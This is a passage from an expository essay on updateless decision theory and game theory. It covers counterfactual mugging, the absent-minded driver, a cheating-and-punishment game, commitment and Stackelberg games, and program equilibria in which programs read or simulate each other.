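½(1 + r) × 1/(1 + r)² = 1/(2(1 + r)).

This falls steadily from 0.50 to 0.25 as r rises from 0 to 1. Hiding low cards more often makes Alice's silence less informative when the card is high.

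Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Hiding a low card costs Alice $0.25, which corresponds to the $100. The policy of hiding low cards saves her $0.75 when the card is high, which corresponds to Omega's reward. Here too, the policy benefits her only if Bob's guess depends on her actual strategy. If Bob were certain to state 1/2 about any hidden card, she would do better to show low cards and hide high ones, even judged from before the deal.

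### The absent-minded driver

A player can also face this kind of conflict without any predictor, if they forget where they have been. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example. A driver in a bar plans the trip home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). A driver who passes both spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look the same, and at the second the driver will not remember having passed the first. Both therefore belong to one information set, which the driver can enter twice on a single trip.

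If the driver cannot randomise, the only strategies are to exit, which is worth 0, and to continue, which is worth 1, so the driver plans to continue. But on reaching an intersection, a driver with this plan thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. The driver therefore wants to exit, even though they always knew they would reach an intersection and so have learned nothing new.

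Randomising improves the plan. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, they get home with probability p(1 − p) and end up at the motel with probability p². The strategy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best strategy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, and its value is 4/3.

The conflict remains, however. A driver who follows this strategy reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Three out of every five intersections they reach are therefore first intersections, so it seems reasonable to assign a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. If the driver now reconsiders p for the rest of the journey, its expected payoff appears to be

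3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. But a driver who used p = 1/3 from the start would expect a payoff of only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein find that only the strategy of continuing with probability 4/9 survives this kind of reconsideration. Its expected payoff from the start of the trip is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is still less than the best plan's.

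The calculation at the intersection is questionable because it varies p while keeping the probability of being at the second intersection at 2/5, although that probability depends on p. Piccione and Rubinstein note that in the usual theory of expected utility, the state of the world must not depend on the agent's actions. Being at the second intersection does depend on them, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first.

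Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox. On their view, a driver can decide only what to do at the current intersection and must take the behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, and so assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first. Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, so continuing now is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 as well. The driver is indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan.

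Piccione and Rubinstein make the same calculation and prove that the best plan passes this test in every problem of this kind, but they are undecided whether it is the right test. The test assumes that the driver's present choice does not affect what the driver does at the other intersection. The driver might equally expect to reason the same way there and reach the same decision. They think both assumptions have some appeal, but they have no doubt that a driver who can commit to the plan in advance should do so.

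Passing the test also doesn't make a strategy good. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a player moves twice and forgets the first move before making the second. Going right both times pays 2, going left both times pays 1, and mixing the two pays 0. A player who expects to go left at one move does best to go left at the other, so "left, left" passes the test although "right, right" is better. The agent that took $10 likewise followed a strategy that passed the test although a better one was available. The one-shot deviation principle fails here because the forgetful player has to change both moves at once to gain anything.

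In 2023 Emanuel Tewolde, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Paul Goldberg described this gap in general terms. In a one-player game with imperfect recall, the value of a strategy is a polynomial in the probabilities the player chooses, such as 4p − 3p². The best strategy maximizes this polynomial. A strategy passes the test of Aumann, Hart and Perry if it meets the conditions on the polynomial's slopes that any maximum must meet, but lower peaks and even some points that are not peaks can also meet them. In the driver's game only one point meets these conditions, so the test gives the right answer, but larger games can have many. They also proved that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. An updateless agent may therefore face a much harder calculation than one that can solve a game backwards, piece by piece.

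The updateless rule does spare the driver from having to estimate where they are, because maximising 4p − 3p² does not require the probability of being at the first intersection. That probability depends on the method of counting. Counting intersections gives 3/5. Counting trips, and dividing each trip's probability equally among the intersections on it, gives 2/3, and the best plan would then fail the test. Piccione and Rubinstein consider both methods reasonable and do not choose between them.

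### One choice at several points

Predictors and forgetfulness can be treated as the same thing. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), AlephNeil, another LessWrong contributor, considers games in which some moves belong to mechanisms that have access to the player's strategy before the player acts. Such a move is equivalent to an extra move by the player, made with the same information as the real one. For example, if Omega predicts by simulating the agent, the simulated agent has the same information as the real agent and makes the same choice.

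cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, puts this into standard game theory. The model is a tree with one player and moves by chance. The player may randomise separately at each point, even within one information set. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected payoff from the start. Counterfactual mugging and the absent-minded driver both fit this model, as do the problems that Dai's 2010 version was meant to solve.

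The cheating game fits too if A is a mechanism rather than a player. Suppose A simulates B's response to being cheated, refrains if the simulated B punishes and cheats otherwise. From B's point of view, the tree looks like this:

```
B ─┬─ punish ──────── A refrains ─────────────────── 2
(simulated)
   └─ do not punish ─ A cheats ─── B ─┬─ punish ──────── 0
                                (real)
                                      └─ do not punish ─ 1
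```

This tree has the same shape as the driver's. B can pass through one information set twice, just as the driver can reach two intersections that look alike. If B punishes with probability p at each point, the strategy is worth 2p + (1 − p)². This is highest at p = 1, so the solution is to punish, and B gets 2.

Backward induction would start at the last point, where B prefers 1 to 0 and does not punish, and then move to the simulated point, where B prefers 2 to 1 and punishes. B cannot follow this plan, because it requires different actions at two points that B can't tell apart. The driver has the same problem, since backward induction selects continuing at the first intersection and exiting at the second, for a payoff of 4. Neither player has a separate last move to solve, because any decision about the last point is also a decision about an earlier one. No subgame starts at the last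 point either, because it would split an information set.

AlephNeil points out that a player who forgets nothing can still work backwards from the end of a game that contains only their own moves and chance moves. The best plan then stays best as play unfolds, so the updateless rule adds nothing in such games. The rule also doesn't settle how to play against people. AlephNeil treats other players as mechanisms whose behaviour one can try to predict, which leaves out the possibility that they have interests and expectations too.

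The model changes counterfactual mugging if Omega simulates the agent, because an agent who seems to see tails might be the simulated one, in which case the coin really landed heads. The simulated and real agents are equally likely, so paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 even by conditional evaluation. LessWrong's entry notes that agents who take this possibility seriously can reach the same conclusion as updateless ones by ordinary reasoning. A disagreement remains only if the agent is sure that it is not a simulation, for example because Omega predicts without making a copy of the agent.

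### Paying in a branch known to be actual

An agent that is sure of this has a simple reason to refuse. The coin has landed tails, Omega will never return, and paying $100 will do no good. Nesov himself says that paying seems absurd from this position. The agent could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads, and it knows that the coin did not. A person who gives up money for the sake of events they know did not happen appears to be confused about what did.

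Several replies in the discussion of Nesov's post appeal to the kind of person one would want to be. Before the toss, anyone would want to be someone who pays after tails, because such people do better on average. But being that kind of person means paying when the coin does land tails. Someone who endorses the strategy before the toss and then refuses to pay never had that strategy, and Omega would have predicted the refusal.

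Critics can accept all of this and still deny that paying is rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues against a closely related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, using a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent faces two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Nearly everyone who leaves the $1,000 gets $1 million, and most people who take both boxes get $1,000. According to the critic, taking both is still rational because the agent can see what is in them and is certain to get $1,000 more, and the predictor is rewarding people for being irrational. Similarly, being disposed to give Omega $100 may be profitable even if handing over the money is not rational.

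In a symmetric version of the problem, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the opposite result. Agents who always pay are certain to end up with $9,900, and agents who always refuse end up with nothing. Paying no longer means sacrificing money for a world that never came about, which removes one possible objection to it. Agents who refuse also can't attribute their result to bad luck with the coin. The critic can still say that each refusal saved $100, because Omega had already fixed its prediction about the opposite result. But agents who always refuse for this reason end up worse off than agents who always pay, however the coin lands.

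The two sides agree on every payoff but disagree about whether to evaluate acts or strategies. Refusing is correct if rationality is a property of single acts, given what the agent knows and can still cause, and paying is correct if it is a property of strategies, given everything that depends on them. Backward induction assumes the first view, so it is not independent evidence against an updateless agent. Similarly, the higher average payoff of updateless agents is evidence only for someone who already thinks that strategies are the right thing to evaluate.

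A separate difficulty is which prior beliefs to use. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise. The strategy of paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − q) and the strategy of refusing is worth 10,000q, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. An agent that meets Omega knows that it has not met No-mega, but if it is updateless, its decision must still depend on how likely No-mega seemed beforehand. Two updateless agents facing the same Omega after the same coin toss can therefore disagree about whether to pay because they started with different values of q, even though both know they have not met No-mega.

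Demski and Garrabrant also object that the rule makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. Real agents think of new possibilities, for which their prior beliefs contain no probability. This may be true of the agent in Nesov's story, which had presumably never considered the deal before Omega appeared. It would then have to reconstruct what it would have believed, and there may be several plausible ways to do so.

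A similar problem arises if Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. For example, it could pay out if a distant digit of pi is even and ask for $100 if it is odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit might give each case a probability of 1/2 and decide to pay. But if the digit is odd, the even case was never possible, and an agent with enough time could have proved this before Omega arrived. cousin_it thinks paying is probably still right, but concedes that the single-player model lacks the detail to show it.

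## When one player is updateless and the other can predict it

Omega has nothing at stake in the coin toss, but A's payoff in the cheating game depends on whether it judges B correctly. Subgame perfection rejects B's threat because B would rather not carry it out. An updateless B ignores that later preference, but this alone doesn't make the threat credible, because B has a reason to choose "punish" only if A knows something about B's strategy.

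### When the threat is worth making

The following calculation does not come from the literature. Let q₁ be the probability that A cheats if B's strategy is to punish, and q₀ the probability that A cheats if it is not. By prior evaluation, B's two strategies are worth

punish: 2(1 − q₁) + 0 × q₁ = 2 − 2q₁

do not punish: 2(1 − q₀) + 1 × q₀ = 2 − q₀

Punishing is therefore better exactly when q₀ is greater than 2q₁. B gains 1 from each cheat the threat prevents, getting 2 instead of 1, and loses 1 on each cheat it fails to prevent, getting 0 instead of 1. So the threat has to prevent more than half of the cheating that would otherwise happen.

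| How A behaves | q₁ | q₀ | Value of "punish" | Value of "do not punish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cheats | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheats by accident once in 100 games | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| Acts on a prediction that is right 60% of the time | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Acts on a prediction that is right 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Acts on a prediction that is always right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

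If A never cheats, B is indifferent. The updateless rule then permits the threat but gives B no reason to make it.

If A cheats only by accident, q₁ and q₀ are equal, because a tremble doesn't depend on what B plans to do. Punishing is then worse than not punishing, however small the tremble is, so an updateless B does not punish, just as subgame perfection requires.

The answer changes if A predicts B's strategy, refrains if it predicts punishment and cheats otherwise. If the prediction is right with probability r, then q₁ is 1 − r and q₀ is r. Punishing is better when r > 2(1 − r), or r > 2/3, so it is not enough for A to predict slightly better than chance. Omega needed an accuracy of only 0.505 because the reward in counterfactual mugging is 100 times the payment.

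The calculation also assumes that A acts on its prediction, which a sensible A might not do. Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time, but A was already 90% sure that B would punish. If the prediction is that B won't punish, then by Bayes's rule A should still think there is a 1/2 chance that B will. Cheating is then worth 1.5 to A and refraining is worth 2, so A refrains whatever the prediction. B's actual strategy no longer affects A's move, and if A sometimes cheats by accident, B does better not to punish. So a fallible predictor can give B a reason to punish only if A is unsure enough about B to act on the prediction.

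### Weak dominance removes the threat without updating

Refusing to update is therefore not enough to justify the threat. Weak dominance also counts against it. In the table of the cheating game, "do not punish" is never worse for B than "punish" and is better if A cheats. B can see this before A moves, so the argument does not require B to learn anything.

Repeated deletion also leads to the backward-induction outcome in longer games without relevant ties, and Apt and Simon prove that the deletions can follow the steps of backward induction exactly. The procedure starts at a last decision point and deletes every strategy of the player there that can reach the point but doesn't make the best move. Each deleted strategy is weakly dominated by one that differs only in making the best move there, since it gives a lower payoff if play reaches that point and the same payoff otherwise. The procedure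 then moves one step towards the start and repeats.

In the centipede game between Ann and Bob, this takes three deletions:

1. Ann's plan to continue twice pays her 3 if Bob continues, and her plan to continue once and then stop pays 4. Both pay 1 if Bob stops, so she can delete the plan to continue twice.
2. In what is left of the table, Bob gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing if Ann continues, and 1 either way if she stops. He can delete "continue".
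3. Ann now gets 2 by stopping and 1 by continuing, so she stops.

Neither player has observed anything, but Bob's deletion still depends on the assumption that if Ann continues once, she will stop at her next turn. The order of deletion also matters. Apt and Simon give an example in which a different order deletes part of the subgame perfect equilibrium.

All of these comparisons hold the other player's strategy fixed. If A instead cheats exactly when B would not punish, the dominance argument still correctly describes the table, but B can no longer use it to determine which strategy is better.

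### How the cheating game entered the debate

Dai introduced the cheating game, without specific payoffs, in a 2009 LessWrong discussion. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that ordinary game theory has many cases where people want to change their plans, and that one should understand those before blaming updating for others. Dai replied that updating was to blame for the ordinary cases too. According to Dai, B drops the plan to punish because B treats the cheating as a fact that nothing can alter. Dai argued that if both players know that A can simulate B or predict it accurately, B should instead reason that deciding to punish makes it more likely that A predicted punishment, and so less likely that A cheated.

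The argument relies on A's ability to predict B as much as on B's refusal to update. Another participant complained that the case was underspecified, since Dai had not explained how much A could find out about B, for example by reading its source code. That is in effect a request for q₁ and q₀. (Dai himself added a further complication, which is that A could reason in the same way as B.)

Being predictable is also not enough if the agent updates. Yudkowsky illustrated this with his own timeless decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a computation that others, such as a predictor, may also be running. An agent that follows this theory still updates on what it sees.

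An updateless agent can handle Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker could keep the money, but an updateless hitchhiker pays, reasoning that someone who would not pay would never have got the ride.

B's position is different once A has cheated, because B expected A not to cheat if B was going to punish. After updating, B may conclude that this expectation was wrong, in which case punishing only reduces its payoff from 1 to 0. Yudkowsky attributed the difficulty to B's payoff depending on its whole strategy, including what it would do in circumstances that never arise. His theory guarantees the best result only when the payoff depends on the decision the agent actually makes. He accepted that an updateless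 B would still punish.

### What B should conclude if a reliable predictor cheats

Yudkowsky was less sure what an updateless B should make of a predictor that cheats anyway. Suppose A is said to be infallible and to cheat only when it will get away with it. B intends to punish cheating but sees that A has cheated. These claims cannot all be true. B might infer that A's move never depended on B's strategy, in which case B had no reason to punish.

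But a B that reasons like this won't punish. An infallible A would foresee that and cheat, so B's inference would bring about the event that prompted it. B avoids this by comparing only whole strategies. If A is infallible, "punish" is worth 2 and "do not punish" is worth 1, so B should follow "punish" even after an observation that the strategy was supposed to make impossible.

This works as long as B can still make sense of the comparison. If B can prove that A has cheated, it is hard to say what it means for B to suppose that A would have refrained. Yudkowsky suggested that B may have to use A's uncertainty about B rather than its own. To decide whether to cheat, A has to work out how B would respond, and the B it imagines also faces a cheating A. B's decision determines what that imagined B does, even if the real A then never cheats.

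One reply to Yudkowsky was that B should never have been certain about A. If A's predictions are right 99% of the time, a B that punishes should expect A to cheat in one game out of a hundred, so there is no contradiction when A does. The policy of punishing still has an expected payoff of 1.98, compared with 1.01 for not punishing.

The punishment looks much stranger, though, under one kind of uncertainty about A. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is a perfect predictor and a 40% chance that A cheats everyone, whatever they plan to do. Then q₁ is 0.4 and q₀ is 1. "Punish" is worth 1.2 and "do not punish" is worth 1, so an updateless B punishes. A perfect predictor would have foreseen this and not cheated, so whenever B sees A cheat, it can be certain that A cheats everyone and that no threat could have deterred it.

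Punishing an A that can't predict B makes sense only because the same policy deters an A that can, much as paying Omega after tails makes sense only because Omega rewards that policy after heads. If the chance that A is a predictor were below 1/2, B would not punish. So learning that A can't be deterred doesn't change whether B punishes once A has moved, though suspecting it beforehand might.

### Adding a commitment to the tree

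A classical game theorist can reply that none of this counts against backward induction, because the original tree does not include a predictor. In that tree, A knows only what it can infer about B's strategy from B's payoffs. If A has another way to learn about B's strategy, the tree should include it.

The reply explains why announcements don't count as commitments. B might tap a baseball bat and describe what happened to the last person who cheated. If this were enough to deter A, it would be worth doing even if B had no intention of using the bat, so A learns nothing from it about what B would do. One participant in the 2009 discussion suspected that this argument tacitly assumes that B has free will and can always change its mind. But the argument applies equally to two deterministic programs, as long as each can see only the other's actions and not its code.

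Now suppose B can visibly bind itself before A moves. The larger game looks like this, with A's payoff first:

```
B ─┬─ commit ──── A ─┬─ refrain ─────────────────────── (2, 2)
   │                 └─ cheat ─── (B has to punish) ─── (0, 0)
   │
   └─ stay free ─ A ─┬─ refrain ─────────────────────── (2, 2)
                     └─ cheat ─── B ─┬─ punish ──────── (0, 0)
                                     └─ do not punish ─ (3, 1)
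```

Backward induction has B commit, as with the opening move that deleted "do not punish", because B gets 2 by committing and only 1 otherwise. No player faces a tie at any step, so this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. B would give up as much as 1 unit of payoff for the ability to commit.

The dominance argument also does not apply to committing, because A now has four strategies. If a free B does not punish, B's payoffs against each strategy are as follows.

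| A's strategy | B commits to punish | B stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Always refrain | 2 | 2 |
| Always cheat | 0 | 1 |
| Refrain only if B commits | 2 | 1 |
| Cheat only if B commits | 0 | 2 |

Against three of A's strategies, staying free is still at least as good for B as committing. It is worse against "refrain only if B commits", the strategy that backward induction selects for A.

Economists call this kind of game a Stackelberg game. A leader irrevocably commits to a course of action, and a follower observes it before moving. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the leader's advantage with a game in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column.

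| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U gives player 1 1 more than D does, whichever column player 2 chooses. If the two move at the same time, player 2 expects U and answers with L, so both get 1. If player 1 first commits to D, player 2 does better with R, and player 1 gets 2. Player 1 does best by committing to an action it would never choose freely, just as B does by committing to punish. Announcing D without committing to it would fail, because player 1 could then gain 1 by switching to U.

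### Committing to a probability

Player 1 can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If player 1 plays U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51, player 2 still prefers R, and player 1's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probabilities approach one half each, player 1's expected payoff approaches 2.5.

In the cheating game, B has to punish cheating only one time in three to deter A. Punishing less often benefits B only if A sometimes cheats by mistake. If A does so in 3% of games, B averages 1.94 by always punishing and 1.96 by punishing with probability 1/3. At exactly 1/3, A is indifferent and is deterred only if it breaks the tie in B's favour, so a cautious B would choose a slightly higher probability.

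Conitzer stresses that committing to a random strategy differs from randomly choosing an action to commit to, because in the second case the follower sees which action was chosen. If B rolls a die to decide whether to commit to punishing, with a one-in-three chance of doing so, and shows A the outcome, A refrains one time in three and cheats otherwise. B then gets 4/3 on average instead of 2.

There is a similar distinction between an A that can read B's probability of punishing and an A that simulates B once and acts on the result. If B punishes with probability 1/3, the first A refrains from cheating, but the second will often see B not punish, and so cheat. Against the second A, B's expected payoff is 2p + (1 − p)², as in the simulation game, where p is B's probability of punishing. B gets only 10/9 at p = 1/3 and does best by punishing every time.

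### If A might not see the commitment

A commitment may also go unnoticed. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies defenders who allocate guards among possible targets without knowing whether an attacker has watched them. If a defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy in the original game, it is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium of the larger game that includes this uncertainty.

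B's threat in the cheating game has the same property, even though that game isn't a security game, because "punish" is both B's best commitment and B's half of the equilibrium "refrain, punish". Suppose A has probability v of finding out whether B has committed, and otherwise has to guess. Then there is an equilibrium in which B commits and A refrains even when A has seen nothing. B gets 2 in this equilibrium. If it didn't commit, it would get 2 if A failed to notice but only 1 if A noticed, for an average of 2 − v. So even a small chance of being seen gives B a reason to commit.

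If v is at most 1/2, however, there is also an equilibrium in which B stays free and A cheats. If B committed instead, it would get 2 only when A noticed, for an average of 2v, whereas it gets 1 by staying free. If v is above 1/2, committing is better for B no matter what A does when it sees nothing.

### Different games or different standards of choice

The commitment game shows that subgame perfection doesn't always rule out deterrence. B gets 2 if it can commit, and also if it is updateless and faces a perfect predictor, so the commitment game might also seem to settle the dispute. Conitzer's impression is that most game theorists would call the game with commitment a different game, not a different solution to the same one. One could say the same about prediction, and then the two sides would agree about how to solve games and disagree only about which game B is playing.

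A prediction is harder to draw in a game tree than a commitment. Chance moves in a standard tree have fixed probabilities, which can't depend on what a player will choose later. If we add a signal about B before A's move but leave B free to choose at the end, backward induction still has B let the cheating pass, whatever the signal was. A can work this out, so A ignores the signal and cheats. To get deterrence, B's decision has to come earlier in the tree.

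The commitment game does this by removing B's later choice. The tree with a simulated B does it by putting the simulated and real decisions in one information set, so that no subgame starts after A cheats. Punishing is compatible with subgame perfection in both trees. But neither tree includes the situation in Dai's example, where B has already been cheated, knows it is real and is free not to punish.

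Conitzer reports a related complaint by the economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested in 1960 that once theorists have written commitments into a standard game, they have abstracted away what they wanted to study. Conitzer thinks both descriptions are useful. Treating the best commitment as a solution to the original table makes it easier to calculate and to compare with Nash equilibrium, while the tree probably gives the clearest account of why rational players would act that way. But his argument concerns leaders who can commit, so it doesn't show that a B who can't commit should act as if it could.

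Some defenders of updateless choice try to close this gap with a single general commitment, in which an agent resolves now to do whatever it would have been best to commit to, even in situations it has not yet imagined. If B can bind itself this way and A can tell, the commitment game describes B accurately and a classical game theorist has no objection to the punishment. The same is true if someone with B's payoffs wrote B as a program and A has read the code, because the designer moved first. Whether B can bind itself is then a question about psychology or engineering.

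The disagreement about rational choice remains if B never made such a commitment and nobody made one for B. *On Functional Decision Theory* attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares the view that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent to have. By that standard, B should punish whenever q₀ is greater than 2q₁, even if B never had an earlier chance to commit. A classical game theorist can accept the inequality as advice about which commitment to make, or which program to write, and still hold that B should take the 1 if it is free to choose.

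## When both players are updateless

If B can deter A by fixing a strategy that A foresees, A can try the same thing on B. Dai raised this problem in the 2009 LessWrong discussion, right after arguing that an updateless B should punish. A might decide to cheat regardless of what it predicts B will do, expecting B to foresee this and see no point in punishing. B could then do nothing to prevent the cheating, so it would do best not to punish and to accept a payoff of 1.

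Dai thought that updateless reasoning had turned a sequential game into a simultaneous one and so added Nash equilibria. Another participant replied that this conversion is standard, and that "never cheat, always punish" and "always cheat, never punish" were both Nash equilibria from the start, although subgame perfection excludes the first. Dai accepted this and restated his point, saying that backward induction "no longer seems reasonable under UDT" and that it was unclear what else could reduce the number of solutions.

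### Counting the solutions

Backward induction leaves one outcome of the cheating game, (3, 1), and Nash equilibrium adds (2, 2). But Nash equilibrium holds the other player's strategy fixed, whereas players who can predict each other might choose strategies that depend on each other's. How many outcomes this allows depends on what each player can secure alone.

- A can get 2 by refraining, whatever B's strategy is. B can hold A to 2 by always punishing.
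- B can get at least 1 by never punishing, whatever A does. A can hold B to 1 by always cheating.

A therefore has no reason to accept an arrangement worth less than 2, and B has no reason to accept one worth less than 1. If the players randomise, their possible average payoffs form a triangle whose corners are the payoffs at the three end points, (0, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The part where A gets at least 2 and B gets at least 1 is a smaller triangle with corners (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1).

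The players reach the corner (2, 1) on average if A cheats with probability 3/4 and B punishes cheating with probability 1/3, although no end point of the game has those payoffs. A then refrains a quarter of the time, cheats unpunished half the time, and cheats and is punished the remaining quarter. A's average is ¼ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2, and B's is ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.

| What a solution has to satisfy | Payoff pairs that remain |
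|---|---|
| Subgame perfection | (3, 1) |
| Nash equilibrium | (3, 1) and (2, 2) |
| Nash equilibrium between strategies that can depend on each other | Every pair in the triangle (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 1) |

Most of these solutions are wasteful, because both players could do better. The only exceptions in the triangle are on the edge from (2, 2) to (3, 1), where the payoffs add up to 4 and one player can gain only if the other loses.

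### Programs that read each other

The last row of the table follows from a theorem about computer programs. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program that chooses a strategy for them. Because programs are text, each one can read the other before choosing.

Tennenholtz starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The programs match, so both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most the payoff of mutual defection. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

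The same method works in the cheating game. Suppose the players want to split the difference between (2, 2) and (3, 1), and both submit this program:

1. If the other program's text is different, cheat when playing as A and punish when playing as B.
2. If the text is the same, cheat with probability 1/2 when playing as A and do not punish when playing as B.

A gets 2.5 on average and B gets 1.5. Without the first instruction, A would rather cheat every time. With it, B is certain to punish A for submitting a different program, so A can get no more than 2 by doing so. Likewise, A is certain to cheat if B submits a different program, so B can get no more than 1.

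Changing the probabilities in the second instruction can produce any other point in the triangle, including the corner (2, 1), where both players get only what they could have secured alone. Tennenholtz proves more generally that, for any number of players, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the players can reach by randomising independently and that give each player at least what that player can secure alone.

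Subgame perfection can't remove any of these equilibria, because the players submit their programs without seeing each other's and a computer then runs them, so neither player has a later decision to make. Programs are a reasonable model of updateless players who know each other's strategies, because an updateless B also follows the chosen strategy after A cheats, even though nothing forces B to.

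Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because the original version was well known in the field before anyone published it. It says that in a repeated game, players who expect to meet again often enough can use the threat of punishment in later rounds to sustain almost any payoffs above what each can secure alone. Tennenholtz's programs do the same in a game played only once.

### Conditional commitments

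Strategies that depend on each other can easily become circular. Suppose two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can fulfil both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the action that results from it. For example, a retailer can respond to the wording of a competitor's advertisement, but not to the price the competitor ends up charging.

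They also let the players randomise jointly. This helps in their game where two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. Players who randomise independently with the same probabilities can average at most 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight or both relinquish. If they use a shared coin toss to decide who fights, each averages 5.

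Kalai and colleagues show how the players can hold such a lottery without an outside referee. Each commitment contains a description of the lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback strategy. If the descriptions match, a fixed rule adds the two numbers, drops any whole part and uses the rest to select the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If one player picks a number at random, the other cannot influence the result. If the descriptions differ, both players use their fallback strategies, which they choose to limit the other player to the payoff that player can guarantee.

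In any two-player game with finitely many strategies, a single set of available commitments can sustain every payoff pair that the players can reach with a joint lottery and that gives each at least what they can secure, while leaving both free to make no commitment. In the cheating game, the players can already reach the whole triangle by randomising independently, so a joint lottery adds no new payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the commitment approach to players with private information, who can agree to reveal it conditionally.

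Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem leaves players with the practical difficulty of coordinating their commitments. They compare the commitments to a stack of contracts in an estate agent's office, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. People who can talk first will probably manage this, but it is hard to see how they would without any communication.

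### Programs that run each other

Tennenholtz's equilibria are especially fragile in this respect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two programs with the same purpose will treat each other as enemies if their code differs slightly. In the cheating game, an extra space in one of the two programs would make A cheat and B punish, giving payoffs of (0, 0).

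A program can avoid this by running the other program. But if each program only runs the other, neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld solved this for the prisoner's dilemma with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends once one of them cooperates immediately, which takes 1/ε programs on average. Both then cooperate. The wording no longer matters because each program responds only to the other's behaviour.

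Cooper and colleagues extend this idea to more players and more complicated strategies. Each program randomly picks which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. In the first round it acts at once. In a later round it simulates how all the programs would act in the earlier rounds, then responds to that history. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs that the players can reach with a joint lottery, as long as each player gets strictly more than they can secure.

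In the cheating game, this covers the whole triangle except the two edges on which A gets exactly 2 or B gets exactly 1. The outcomes (2, 2) and (3, 1) are on those edges, but they don't need simulations. A program that always refrains and one that always punishes are in equilibrium at (2, 2), and a program that always cheats and one that never punishes are in equilibrium at (3, 1).

Without shared random numbers, simulation works less well, because a player can deviate at random and hope the simulation misses it. One of Cooper and colleagues' examples resembles the cheating game. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles the money, and player 2 then either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Player 1 wants to send the money only if player 2 will return the $4.

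Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 is fair. A player 2 who is greedy with probability g then receives the money with probability 1 − g and expects

(1 − g)(2 + 4g).

Always being fair gives player 2 an expected payoff of 2, but being greedy a quarter of the time gives 2.25. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2 expects

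(1 − g)²(2 + 4g) = 2 − 6g² + 4g³,

which is highest at g = 0. Player 2 therefore does best to be fair every time. Extra simulations don't solve the problem in every game, however. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs of this kind cannot sustain everything that Tennenholtz's can.

### When both players hold out

These results establish which outcomes are possible, but not which strategy A or B should choose. The danger is that each chooses the strategy from its own favourite equilibrium. A prefers (3, 1), so it cheats regardless of what it predicts, and B prefers (2, 2), so it punishes regardless. Both then get 0, less than either could have secured by giving way.

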